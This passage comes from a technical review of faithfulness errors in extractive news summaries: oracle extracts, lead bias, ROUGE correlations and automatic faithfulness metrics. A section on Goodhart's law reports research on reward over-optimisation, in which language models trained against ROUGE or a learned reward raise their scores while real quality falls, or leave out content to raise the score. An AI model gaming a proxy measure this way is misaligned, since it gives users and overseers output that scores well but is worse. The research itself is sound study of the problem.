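| Early | 46.17 | 50.52 | 91% |
| Middle | 30.90 | 47.92 | 64% |
| Late | 20.18 | 42.21 | 48% |

*Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning* repeats the test with only those articles whose oracle has exactly three sentences. In the early group, Lead-3 scored 49.33 and the oracle 49.51, so the opening was almost as good as the best possible extract by this measure. In the other two groups, Lead-3 scored 30.90 and 19.80, while the oracle scored 47.02 and 43.81.

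Some decline is inevitable because the groups are defined by how far the best-matching sentences are from the opening, so the test is more useful for showing how large the decline is. The early and late groups are extremes, each with less than 1 per cent of the test set. Lead-3 averages about 31 across the whole set, so the middle group is close to a typical article.

Trained systems did little better than Lead-3 on late articles. The best one that Grenander and colleagues tested scored 22.12, two points above Lead-3 and 20 below the oracle. They noticed that common words in the early group tended to concern British politics, while those in the late group were often about British football. Replacing Lead-3 with one of these trained systems would therefore improve summaries of such football reports only slightly, and would raise the risk of broken references.

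Weak openings also seem common by a different measure. Zhu and colleagues wanted to train abstractive systems using the first three sentences of news articles in place of human summaries. To screen the openings, they calculated what share of each one's words, excluding very common ones, also appeared in the rest of the article. The median in CNN/Daily Mail was 47 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the reference summaries. Of the articles they had collected from the web, 83 per cent fell short of the 65 per cent they required.

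This probably exaggerates the problem, because Zhu and colleagues needed openings that a system could reconstruct from the rest of the article, which is a stricter requirement than being a good summary. An opening can fail to meet it because it is vague, but also because it states the main facts so fully that the journalist never repeats them.

### Can leaving something out mislead?

The opening of the Memories Pizza story is useless as a summary, but it probably wouldn't mislead anyone. The word "it" refers to standing up for what you believe, there is no linking term whose counterpart is missing, and the opening makes no claim about the event. It would probably receive no error marks in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, but neither would an empty summary. Lead-3's error score of 0.05 is therefore evidence that its extracts rarely mislead, but not that readers learn what happened from them.

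The steak-contest article is a harder case, because its first three sentences introduce the two sides but leave out who won. Some readers will take "didn't seem" fair in the first sentence as a hint of a surprise, but others will wrongly assume that the mother lost.

Contiguity cannot prevent this kind of error, because words that signal a reversal usually come in its second half. An invented article shows the problem:

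1. "Police arrested the team's coach on Monday."
2. "A parent had accused him of stealing club funds."
3. "He denied taking any money."
4. "But officers released him that evening and apologised for the mistake."

Lead-3 would take the first three sentences. Every pronoun in them has its antecedent, and no linking word is missing the text it connects to, because "but" is in the sentence that Lead-3 leaves out. A reader would still conclude that the coach remains under suspicion. An extract of sentences 1 and 4 would be shorter and more faithful, even though it skips sentences 2 and 3.

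Annotators could label such a case "other misleading information". But both had to agree on this label, which might hide some of Lead-3's failures, because people can disagree about what an unfinished story implies. The rule applied to the other systems too, so it may not have changed the comparison much.

The annotators could also read the full article, which helped them notice a reversal, yet they marked only five errors of any type in Lead-3. So openings that clearly misled readers about the outcome were uncommon in this sample, which fits the habit of putting the outcome first.

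Huang and colleagues treat omission more strictly. They count a missing key point as an accuracy error and rate it "critical", the most serious level, if a whole important sentence is missing. By that standard, the opening of the Memories Pizza story fails badly. The stricter view suits people who will read only the summary and need to know the main event. But it leaves out a difference in risk, since readers who see three general remarks about belief know they haven't learned the news and so are less likely to be misled than readers who see the coach's arrest and think they have.

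### Research papers, meetings and personal stories

The two advantages are easier to tell apart in texts other than news, because the openings of those texts keep their references but may not contain the main point. Kedzie and colleagues used ROUGE-2 recall to compare openings, trained systems and greedy oracles on several kinds of text. They set the summary length at 100 words for news, 75 for personal stories from Reddit, 200 for medical papers from PubMed and 290 for transcripts of office meetings.

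| Type of text | Opening | Best trained system | Oracle | Opening as a share of the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 24.4 | 25.6 | 36.2 | 67% |
| New York Times news | 32.3 | 35.9 | 48.9 | 66% |
| Reddit stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 67% |
| PubMed papers | 9.3 | 17.7 | 25.0 | 37% |
| Office meetings | 2.0 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 23% |

The opening sentences did poorly as summaries of papers and meetings. The best trained systems scored about twice as high on papers and about three times as high on meetings. A paper usually begins with background and reaches its findings much later, and a meeting may not begin with its decisions.

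More surprisingly, the opening did as well relative to the oracle on Reddit stories as it did on news. This may be because almost any 75 words of a story would match its summary about equally well, and not because the stories begin with their main point. When Kedzie and colleagues shuffled the sentences of the training stories, the trained system's score hardly changed (13.6 before and 13.5 after), so sentence position gave it no advantage. The test set also had only 48 stories.

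Shuffling did not hurt performance on meetings either, but on papers it lowered the score from 17.7 to 14.9. So position helps a system find important sentences in a paper, even though the opening is not the right place to look.

These figures measure overlap, and errors should follow a different pattern. Because the first sentences of a paper or a story are contiguous, they should have few broken references, just as in news. They may be more likely than news openings to mislead by omission, because a paper can begin with an accepted view that its results contradict, and a story can end in a way its opening doesn't suggest. Nobody appears to have annotated such openings for faithfulness.

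## Do higher ROUGE scores go with more errors or fewer?

Across all 16 systems in the annotation study, higher ROUGE-2 scores tended to go with more errors, but among the 14 systems that had no access to the reference summary, higher scores tended to go with fewer.

### Two oracles reverse the correlation

In Zhang and colleagues' results, higher ROUGE-2 scores went with more errors, with a Pearson correlation of +0.71. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The paper reports the figure as −0.71 because Zhang and colleagues reversed the sign of the ROUGE scores. They were testing whether metrics could detect errors and wanted a high value to mean an unfaithful summary.

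The next table shows how this figure changes as systems are removed. The first row comes from Zhang and colleagues, with the sign restored, and the other rows are new calculations from their published scores.

| Systems compared | Number | Correlation of ROUGE-2 with errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16 | +0.71 |
| Without the discourse-unit oracle | 15 | +0.21 |
| Without either oracle | 14 | −0.75 |
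| Also without MI-unsup and both versions of TextRank | 11 | −0.12 |
| Also without Lead-3 | 10 | −0.52 |

The two oracles have by far the highest ROUGE-2 scores, so they largely determine the slope of the line. A rank correlation is less sensitive to them because it uses only the order of the systems. In the usual direction, the rank correlation across all 16 systems is −0.14. Without the oracles it is −0.70, close to the Pearson figure.

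The positive correlation comes from two extreme points, and most of the negative correlation comes from three weak systems, MI-unsup and the two versions of TextRank. These three have the lowest ROUGE-2 scores (8.92 to 11.06) and, apart from the oracles, the most errors. Without them, the negative correlation almost disappears.

The −0.12 for the remaining 11 systems is also fragile, because it depends heavily on Lead-3, which has a middling ROUGE-2 score and by far the fewest errors. The correlation among the eight trained systems alone is −0.63, but this doesn't establish that better training both raises ROUGE and reduces errors, because the differences in their error marks could be due to chance. The marks range only from 22 to 36, with a standard deviation of about 4, and chance alone would produce one of about 5. The study can't show which of these eight systems is the most faithful,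 so it can't show whether ROUGE predicts faithfulness among them.

The correlation also varies by type of error. Across all 16 systems, ROUGE-2 has a correlation of +0.88 with incomplete discourse and +0.78 with incorrect discourse, but only +0.39 with incomplete coreference and almost none with other misleading information. The discourse-unit oracle has the highest ROUGE-2 score and cuts sentences into pieces, so it probably accounts for much of the correlation with discourse errors.

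Among ordinary extractive systems, these results don't suggest that those with higher ROUGE scores are more misleading. But choosing the system with the highest ROUGE score wouldn't give the most faithful summaries either, since MatchSumm scored higher than Lead-3 but made far more errors.

### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure can stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target. Ordinary summarisers usually get a high ROUGE score by finding important sentences. A search for the highest possible score also favours anything else that raises it, such as leaving out a sentence that explains who "he" is.

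Researchers who train AI systems call a similar problem reward over-optimisation. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between a proxy measure and the real goal grows as optimisation gets stronger. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions kept improving on the proxy measure, reaching 72 per cent, but its score on the measure of real quality peaked at 31.2 per cent and then fell.

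An imperfect measure does not always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a measure that is wrong by the same amount for every output. Such a measure still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. Choosing the highest score can do harm when the measure's errors favour the outputs that get selected, as when ROUGE penalises a sentence that supplies context.

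A correlation across ordinary systems therefore says little about what happens at the maximum. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, give a formula for the effect of gentle optimisation. Let $d$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved from the original pool of outputs. The average quality $Q$, as judged by people, is then approximately

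$$Q(d)\approx Q(0)+A\sqrt{d}+Bd.$$

The coefficient $A$ depends on how well the measure tracks human ratings across the whole pool. $B$ adjusts for how good the outputs are as selection begins to concentrate on high scores. If $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative, quality rises at first but the gains shrink. Two measures that correlate equally well with human ratings can have different values of $B$, so optimising them can give different results.

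Choi and colleagues tested the formula on several datasets, including the human ratings in *SummEval*, but only up to $d=0.10$. Oracle extraction is far outside this range. Even taking the better of two random summaries gives $d=\ln 2-\tfrac12\approx 0.19$. If all 9,139 three-sentence extracts of an average CNN/Daily Mail article were equally likely to begin with, choosing the best one would give $d=\ln 9{,}139\approx 9.1$.

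### How well does the oracle fit the law?

Oracle extracts show what can happen when overlap is the only target, but they are not a typical case of Goodhart's law. Researchers built oracles to find the upper limit of overlap by searching with access to the reference summary, not to write summaries for readers. An oracle works as intended, and its errors don't show that a summariser in use has failed.

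The law also implies that the measure tracked the goal before anyone optimised for it. For faithfulness, the evidence of this is thin, because the −0.75 correlation among ordinary systems depends mostly on three of them. The annotation study also compared 16 different systems and did not optimise one system more and more strongly for ROUGE. Doing so would show whether and when errors begin to rise.

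The law applies more directly when researchers treat the oracle as an ideal extract, for example by training other systems to imitate it. Even a perfect match with the reference may be a poor goal. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had people rate CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 1 to 7. Lead-3 averaged 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54. Length accounted for part of the gap, but Lead-3 would still have averaged an estimated 5.68 at the references' length.

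To check for mistakes, the researchers examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which Lead-3 won by at least three points. In 13, the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. Editors often write these reference highlights for people who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out.

### What happened when researchers optimised ROUGE

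Experiments on abstractive summaries come closer to a direct test, because researchers optimised ROUGE and then asked people about the results. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compares three ways of training a neural network. The first was supervised training, in which the network learns to predict each next word of the reference summary. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the network wrote two versions of a summary, one by sampling words at random according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word. Training then made the random version more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower. The third method combined supervised training with reinforcement learning.

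People recruited online rated summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 10. Five people rated each summary without knowing which method had produced it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training only on ROUGE-L gave the highest ROUGE scores and the lowest human ratings. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, included "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain." In the article, Lewis Hamilton out-qualified and beat Rosberg at the Bahrain Grand Prix, and Button's car failed before the start. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised version and 44.00 for the combined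 one. The other two summaries also contained false statements, so the example does not show that the ROUGE reward caused the falsehood.

Combining the two methods raised both ROUGE and the human ratings above those of supervised training, so rewarding ROUGE lowered the ratings only when nothing else kept the text readable. Paulus and colleagues did not assess faithfulness, and an extractive system that copies whole sentences could not produce fragments like these.

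The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is more like an oracle search. They had a language model write up to 2,048 summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, which is computed against the reference summary. They repeated the search using reward models, networks trained to predict which of two summaries a person would prefer.

People compared the selected summaries with the references. Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve quality. Quality peaked after less optimisation, and at a much lower level, than with selection by a reward model. Too much optimisation also seemed to lower quality much faster with ROUGE than with the reward model.

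ROUGE also became less accurate at predicting which of two summaries people preferred as the summaries improved. It matched their choice about 57 per cent of the time when both summaries came from models with ordinary supervised training. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, the rate fell to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

Reward models can fail in the same way. In another experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, light optimisation against an early reward model improved summaries, but under strong optimisation the model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. So replacing ROUGE with a measure based on human judgement only delays the problem.

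More recent systems still have this problem. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that summarises what several data sources contain about a person. One version was trained with a reward based on the probability that another model gave to the correct answer in a prediction task after reading the summary. The reward rose during training, but the summaries focused increasingly on the person's activities and included little from the other sources. This resembles selection errors in extracts, because the model raised its score by leaving out content that contributed little to the score.

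### Do trained extractors inherit the oracle's errors?

The eight trained systems in the annotation study had error scores of 0.22 to 0.36, between those of Lead-3 and the oracles. One would expect this if the systems had partly learned to choose sentences as an oracle does. An oracle's labels mark which sentences to include, but not which other sentences a reader needs to understand them.

The usual training method may add another problem. Xu and Lapata point out that greedy search chooses each sentence based on those it has already chosen, while a typical trained extractor scores every sentence independently. Such an extractor can select a sentence that begins with "he" regardless of whether it has also selected the sentence that names him.

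But systems that never learn from a reference summary make similar errors, so the trained systems' middle position does not show the effect of training alone. PacSum with word counts had an error score of 0.33, and both versions of TextRank did worse than every trained system. Almost any method that picks scattered sentences can separate a pronoun from its antecedent. The trained systems may make fewer errors than the oracles simply because they imitate the oracles badly and take many more sentences from the opening, as Grenander and colleagues found.

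The kind of training made no clear difference either. Four of the eight systems used reinforcement learning, and *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) lists ROUGE as the reward for three of them. The four reinforcement learning systems had an average error score of 0.29, compared with 0.26 for the other four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

To isolate the effect of the training signal, researchers need to change only the reward. Böhm and colleagues came close to this with a system that selects sentences and then rewrites them. They trained its selector once with ROUGE and once with a reward learned from 2,500 human ratings of summaries. Three people then rated both versions on 20 articles, using a three-point scale.

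The ROUGE version had the higher ROUGE-1 score (40.9 against 39.2) but the lower average rating (1.75 against 2.20). The version with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75 per cent of the articles, and the ROUGE version on 15 per cent. The raters judged faithfulness together with content, brevity and grammar, so the size of any effect on faithfulness is unknown. Six summaries from the ROUGE version contained repetition, compared with two from the other, which may explain part of the gap in ratings. Böhm and colleagues also limited the length of the summaries from the learned-reward version, so the reward was not the only difference between the two.

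Other results for this system are mixed. Chen and Bansal (2018) introduced it in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* and had people compare its summaries of 100 articles with those of the earlier system by See and colleagues. People preferred the system with the ROUGE reward for both relevance and readability. As with the combined training of Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE guided only part of the process, rewarding the choice of sentences, while ordinary supervised training taught the system to rewrite them.

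Human ratings of quality are also a poor substitute for counting errors. Böhm and colleagues had five people rate extracts of 30 articles for content and brevity. Refresh averaged 2.27 out of 3, and the sentence selector from Chen and Bansal's system, used without the rewriting step, averaged 1.66. In the annotation study, Refresh had 36 error marks and the same selector, listed as RNN Ext RL, had 27. That difference is within chance, but it is no evidence that the extracts people preferred were more faithful. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would train one extractor with ROUGE and again with a different signal, then have annotators mark the same five types of error in both sets of extracts.

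## Can automatic faithfulness metrics detect these errors?

Software that checks whether a source supports a summary misses most of the errors in oracle extracts. Zhang and colleagues tested ROUGE and four faithfulness metrics on the 1,600 extracts their annotators labelled, and only one metric had more than a weak correlation with the labels. They then built ExtEval, a metric designed for extracts, which did better. Language models can now judge a whole summary against its source, but the recent studies described below did not test them on oracle extracts.

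### Why copied sentences pass

Many faithfulness metrics divide a summary into small pieces, check each piece against the source and average the results. Let $e(D,s)$ be 1 if the source $D$ supports the sentence $s$, and 0 if not. A summary of $k$ sentences then scores

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e(D,s_i).$$

Every sentence of an extract appears in the source, so an accurate checker gives each one a score of 1, and the average is 1 whichever sentences the system chose. All 9,139 possible three-sentence extracts of an average CNN/Daily Mail article would get a perfect score.

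In the invented article about a mayor and a union leader, the oracle extract was "Mayor Tom Cole will resign in June. He called the pay offer an insult." A checker that takes one sentence at a time accepts both sentences because both are in the article. It misses the error, which is that "he" now appears to mean Cole instead of the union leader. Checking smaller pieces, such as a verb and its subject, doesn't help, because "he" is the subject of "called" in the article too.

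### How four existing metrics work

FactCC is a neural network that classifies each summary sentence as supported by the source or not, and averages the results. Its developers trained it on sentences copied from source texts, labelled faithful, and on altered copies, labelled unfaithful. It therefore learned to classify any sentence copied from the source as faithful.

DAE tests whether the source entails each grammatical link between a pair of words, such as a verb and its subject, then averages the results. These links are all within sentences, so Zhang and colleagues expected DAE, like FactCC, to miss errors that arise between sentences.

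QuestEval generates questions from both texts. It answers the summary's questions using the source, which gives a precision score, and the source's questions using the summary, which gives a recall score. It then combines the two scores as F1 does. In principle, this can expose a wrong pronoun. If the question is who called the pay offer an insult, the answer appears to be Cole in the extract but Patel in the article.

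BERTScore compares words using BERT, a language model that represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) that also depends on the surrounding words. For each word in the summary, it finds the most similar word in the other text, which here is the source. Its precision is the average of these similarities:

$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\cos(x_i,y_j),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the vectors of the summary's words and $y_j$ those of the source's words. A copied word can score below 1 if the words around it have changed, so BERTScore may respond to lost context. But a low score does not show which word lost its context, or whether the change misleads anyone.

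### How the metrics score the oracles and Lead-3

| Measure | Better score | Lead-3 | Sentence oracle | Discourse-unit oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | Higher | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| DAE error | Lower | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| QuestEval | Higher | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore precision | Higher | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Annotators' error score | Lower | 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.04 |

DAE gives the discourse-unit oracle a perfect score, although annotators found more errors in that oracle's extracts than in any other system's. QuestEval also scores the oracle higher than Lead-3, possibly in part because QuestEval's recall score rises when a summary covers more of the article, whether or not the summary is misleading.

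FactCC and BERTScore ranked the three systems in the same order as the annotators did, though FactCC's agreement is partly luck. The sentence oracle copies whole sentences, so by FactCC's own standard it should have scored 1.00. FactCC gave only 0.90 to NeuSumm and BERT+LSTM+PN+RL, two trained systems that received fewer than half as many error marks as the sentence oracle. FactCC may have scored the discourse-unit oracle low because it produces sentence fragments, which look more like the altered sentences in FactCC's training data.

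BERTScore differs little between the systems. NeuSumm scored 0.91, slightly below the sentence oracle's 0.92, although it made far fewer errors. Someone using BERTScore would correctly identify the discourse-unit oracle as the worst system, but could easily prefer the sentence oracle to NeuSumm.

### Do the scores identify faulty summaries?

A metric is more useful if it can identify individual faulty extracts, so that people know which ones to check. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between each metric and the annotators' labels across all 1,600 summaries. In the table, a positive number means that worse metric scores went with more errors. The last column uses the number of error types in each summary.

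| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Misleading information | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

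BERTScore has the highest overall correlation with error counts, at 0.37, which means it accounts for about 14 per cent of their variation (0.37 squared). QuestEval should be able to find incorrect coreference, but its correlation with that error is only 0.09. FactCC's one notable result is a correlation of 0.24 with incorrect discourse, but only 18 summaries had this error.

### ExtEval, a metric for extracts

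Zhang and colleagues designed ExtEval to detect the links that extraction breaks. It has four steps, three of which score a summary as 0 or 1.

1. **Wrong antecedents.** Coreference software groups the expressions in a text that refer to the same thing. ExtEval runs it separately on the article and the extract. If the same expression belongs to different groups in the two texts, the extract gets 1. In the story about the North Korean ship, "they" belongs with the crew in the article but with "the vessel and crew" in the extract.
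2. **Missing antecedents.** ExtEval looks at the first expression in each of the extract's groups. If it is a pronoun or a phrase such as "the ship", and the article mentions the same thing earlier in other words, the extract gets 1.
3. **Broken connections.** ExtEval searches for 14 linking terms, including "but", "also", "however" and "on one side". If the extract has one of these terms without the neighbouring sentence it needs, it gets 1. It also gets 1 if it includes a piece of a sentence without the piece before it. This step cannot distinguish incorrect from incomplete discourse.
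4. **Difference in sentiment.** Other software rates how positive or negative each sentence is. ExtEval averages the ratings for the article and for the extract, and adds the absolute difference, a number from 0 to 1.

The total therefore runs from 0 to 4. If the software groups the words correctly, an extract from the Everest article that opens with "But they do leave their trash" gets 1 point because "they" comes before any mention of the climbers, and another because the extract omits the sentence before "But". Any difference in sentiment adds to these 2 points.

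ExtEval correlates at 0.54 with the annotators' total, so it accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation, twice as much as BERTScore. Most of this comes from the second and third steps, each of which correlates at 0.42 with the total on its own, higher than BERTScore. The sentiment step correlates at only 0.14 with misleading information, the error it is meant to catch.

Sentiment is a crude test for a misleading selection. In the invented story about a coach whom police arrest and then release with an apology, the first three sentences have no broken reference or connection, so the missing apology could affect only the sentiment step's score. An extract that was too gloomy but left out nothing important would get the same score. In the steak-contest extract, the third step should give a useful warning by flagging "on one side" without "on another".

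ExtEval is better at comparing systems than at comparing individual summaries. Across the 16 systems, its average score correlates at 0.96 with the annotators' average, compared with 0.75 for FactCC and 0.74 for BERTScore. The two oracles could explain these high correlations, as they did for ROUGE. Recalculating from the published scores without the oracles lowers ExtEval's correlation only slightly, to about 0.91, but lowers BERTScore's to about 0.5 and FactCC's to about 0.3.

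ExtEval gives Lead-3 a score of 0.28, the sentence oracle 0.98 and the discourse-unit oracle 1.65. Lead-3's score probably comes mainly from the sentiment step, since an unbroken extract from the start of the article leaves little for the other steps to detect. ExtEval wrongly rates MI-unsup slightly worse than the sentence oracle, although annotators found far fewer errors in MI-unsup's extracts.

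### How reliable is the test of ExtEval?

Zhang and colleagues checked by hand the 32 incorrect coreferences that ExtEval reported and judged 28 to be real, a precision of 87.5 per cent. Compared with the 60 incorrect coreferences that annotators had marked, this gives a recall of 46.7 per cent. On these figures, ExtEval's warnings are usually right, but an extract without a warning may still contain an incorrect coreference.

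The recall figure may be too high. The first step's correlation with the annotators' labels for incorrect coreference is only 0.25. It would have been about 0.63 if all 28 real errors had been among the 60 that annotators marked. Assuming that each reported error was in a different summary, a correlation of 0.25 implies that annotators had given this label to only about 12 of the 32 summaries. The manual check may have accepted errors that the annotators had missed or labelled differently. In that case, there would be at least 76 real errors, and ExtEval would have found at most 37 per cent of them.

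ExtEval also had advantages over the other metrics in this test. Its lists of pronouns and linking terms contain words frequent in the same 1,600 summaries. The list of linking terms leaves out "because" and "as a result", terms that could matter more in other texts. Zhang and colleagues also compared several sentiment programs on this data and kept the one that agreed best with the annotators. They did not hold back separate summaries for the final test, so the 0.54 may be somewhat higher than ExtEval would achieve on new extracts.

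The annotators' labels may not be fully independent of ExtEval, because the coloured groups of expressions on their screens came from the coreference model that ExtEval uses. If a wrong colour led an annotator to miss an error or report a false one, ExtEval would probably make the same mistake, and the two would appear to agree. Annotators were told to treat the colours with caution, which reduces this risk, but the study has no comparison with annotators who worked without the colours.

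A second test used human ratings from *SummEval*, which has four extractive systems. The results were mixed. Positive correlations here mean that a metric gave better scores to summaries that experts rated as more consistent with the article.| Correlation | ExtEval | BERTScore precision | QuestEval | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual summaries, Pearson | 0.10 | 0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Individual summaries, rank | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.11 |
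| System averages, Pearson | 0.31 | −0.30 | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| System averages, rank | 0.60 | 0.00 | −0.68 | 0.40 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that ExtEval has the best rank correlations and conclude that it generalises well. But BERTScore has a higher Pearson correlation than ExtEval across individual summaries, and FactCC has a much higher one across systems. None of the correlations across individual summaries is strong.

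This test is weak evidence about any of the metrics. The four systems' average consistency ratings differed by no more than 0.02 points, and a scale based on entailment does not penalise most of the errors ExtEval is designed to detect. A proper test would need new extracts in which annotators had marked broken references and connections.

### Language-model judges

A language model can read an article and a whole summary together, so it could detect that "he" now refers to someone else. Whether it does depends partly on how researchers use it. In *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025) split each summary into sentences and have the model judge each one separately, and they report that splitting helped. One of their trained judges reached 87.7 per cent accuracy on FRANK, the benchmark of unfaithful summaries, with faithful and unfaithful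 sentences weighted equally. But such a judge receives "He called the pay offer an insult" without the sentence about the mayor, so it can find the same words in the article but cannot detect that the extract changes who "he" is.

A judge that receives the whole summary may still be told to assess each sentence individually. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) checks each sentence of a conversation summary for a specified error. Its simplest prompt defines an error as something that contradicts the conversation or adds new information, and a copied sentence does neither when considered on its own.

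*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines a summary's faithfulness as the share of its sentences that are factually correct. Annotators had four error labels: information from outside the source, a wrong entity, a wrong relation, and a sentence that contradicts the source. A wrong pronoun might count as a wrong entity, but there is no label for a missing antecedent or lost context. In English, faithfulness scores from the four language models tested correlated with human scores at 0.55 to 0.67. Even a model that agreed perfectly with the human scores could miss most of the errors found in extracts.

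Judging the whole summary at once can still be inaccurate. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, asked Llama 3, an openly available language model, to judge complete summaries of CNN articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would give 50 per cent. A single copy of the model reached 60.2 per cent. A debate between four copies, two of which had to start by calling the summary faithful and two unfaithful, raised this to 66.9 per cent, and combining three separate debates raised it to 69.1.

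The debates found more errors but also produced more false alarms. Koupaee and colleagues suspect that some judges rejected summaries for "superficial reasons" such as a lack of context or omitted details. These objections counted as mistakes because the judges' guidelines say that a summary is consistent if its individual facts are correct. But missing context is what makes many extracts misleading, so the debates may have picked up some useful warning signs that the guidelines told the judges to ignore.

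In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on coreference and discourse errors. They had language models write summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, then insert a specific type of error into each. To make coreference errors, the models swapped pronouns or attributed one person's actions to another. To make discourse errors, they reversed a relation between two events, for example by turning a cause into an effect. Other models then had to name the type of error, if there was one.

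| Judge | Coreference errors named correctly | Discourse errors named correctly | Error-free texts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 3% | 85% |
| o3 | 44% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 17% | 41% |
| Specially trained checker | 95% | 87% | 89% |

The scoring was strict, because a judge that detected an error but mislabelled it got no credit. Judges do much better when they only have to decide whether the source supports a text. GPT-5 averaged 85.9 per cent on six such benchmarks, using an F1-based score. The percentages for discourse errors seem to come from only about 30 examples. All three general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better.

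Bai and colleagues trained the specialised checker, a small language model, on errors made by the same method. The checker still did well when a different model inserted the errors, though its average accuracy over all categories fell from 90.9 to 80.7 per cent. This suggests that the general-purpose models scored low more because they lacked suitable training or instructions than because language models are inherently unable to detect these errors.

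Even the trained checker might miss many errors in extracts, because the inserted errors change what the text states, whereas an extract more often leaves out something the reader needs. Bai and colleagues have no category for a pronoun without an antecedent or a "but" without the statement it contrasts with. They also report that the models they used to create errors had difficulty telling factually incomplete statements from legitimate simplifications, a distinction a judge of extracts would also have to make.

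### Newer labels for lost context

Koupaee and colleagues argue that some summaries are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful. They call a summary ambiguous if it has several plausible interpretations, some faithful to the source and others not. "He eats an apple" fits this definition as a summary of the source about Jack and John. Their scheme has 16 types of ambiguity, three of which resemble problems in extracts.

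- **Decontextualisation** means removing context in a way that changes the meaning. In their example, an expert at a conference describes a hypothetical cyberattack that could leave millions without power for weeks, and the summary presents this as a warning about a real threat. The extract about the quintuplets has a similar fault, because it drops the words "Early news reports said".
- **Conflation** means merging separate pieces of information so that the relationship between them is wrong. In their example, a council approves more money for libraries and postpones a decision on longer park hours, and the summary reports longer library hours. The extract that seems to say 200 climbers died cleaning up Everest joins two separate facts in a similar way.
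- **Unclear reference** has no category of its own and falls under "other meaning phenomenon". The example is a summary that mentions "her endorsement of him" without naming either politician.

If a summary credits a statement to the wrong speaker, Koupaee and colleagues classify this as an ordinary factual error rather than an ambiguous reference, because anyone can check the source to see who said it. The extract that attributes the union leader's remark to the mayor would probably count as a factual error too, if readers agreed that "he" meant the mayor.

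Linguists applied the scheme to 770 sentences from meeting summaries and found 131 ambiguous. They applied the conflation label 28 times and the decontextualisation label 14 times. Agreement between annotators was modest at first (0.40, where 1 is perfect) and rose to 0.73 after two experts reviewed every case.

Language models could detect this ambiguity to some extent. Llama 3's balanced accuracy was 59.3 per cent when it was given only the list of ambiguity types, and 71.4 per cent when it was also given the arguments from the debates. However, the linguists labelled one sentence at a time, and Koupaee and colleagues leave open whether an ambiguity can extend over several sentences, as it often does in extracts.

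*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) comes closer to what extracts need, with a checklist of questions about the summary as a whole. One is whether the summary credits someone with an action or opinion that the source doesn't, which would cover the remark wrongly attributed to the mayor. Another is whether it makes causal links that the source does not support, which would cover the climbers' deaths. A third is whether it omits a qualification or exception "that changes the interpretation of the information", as the extract about the quintuplets does. No question in this group is about whether each pronoun has a clear antecedent, so an extract that opens with "But they do leave their trash" could still pass.

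## Can extracts be made faithful without giving up content?

Present evidence suggests that extracts can be made only partly faithful without giving up content. In the news experiments that measured the effect, repairs usually lowered ROUGE scores by less than one point, but each repair deals with only some of the errors. No test had annotators count all five error types before and after a repair.

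How much content an extract must give up to be faithful depends on the method. For example, in the oracle extract of the invented article about the mayor and the union leader, Raj Patel, the "he" who called the pay offer an insult seems to be the mayor instead of Patel.

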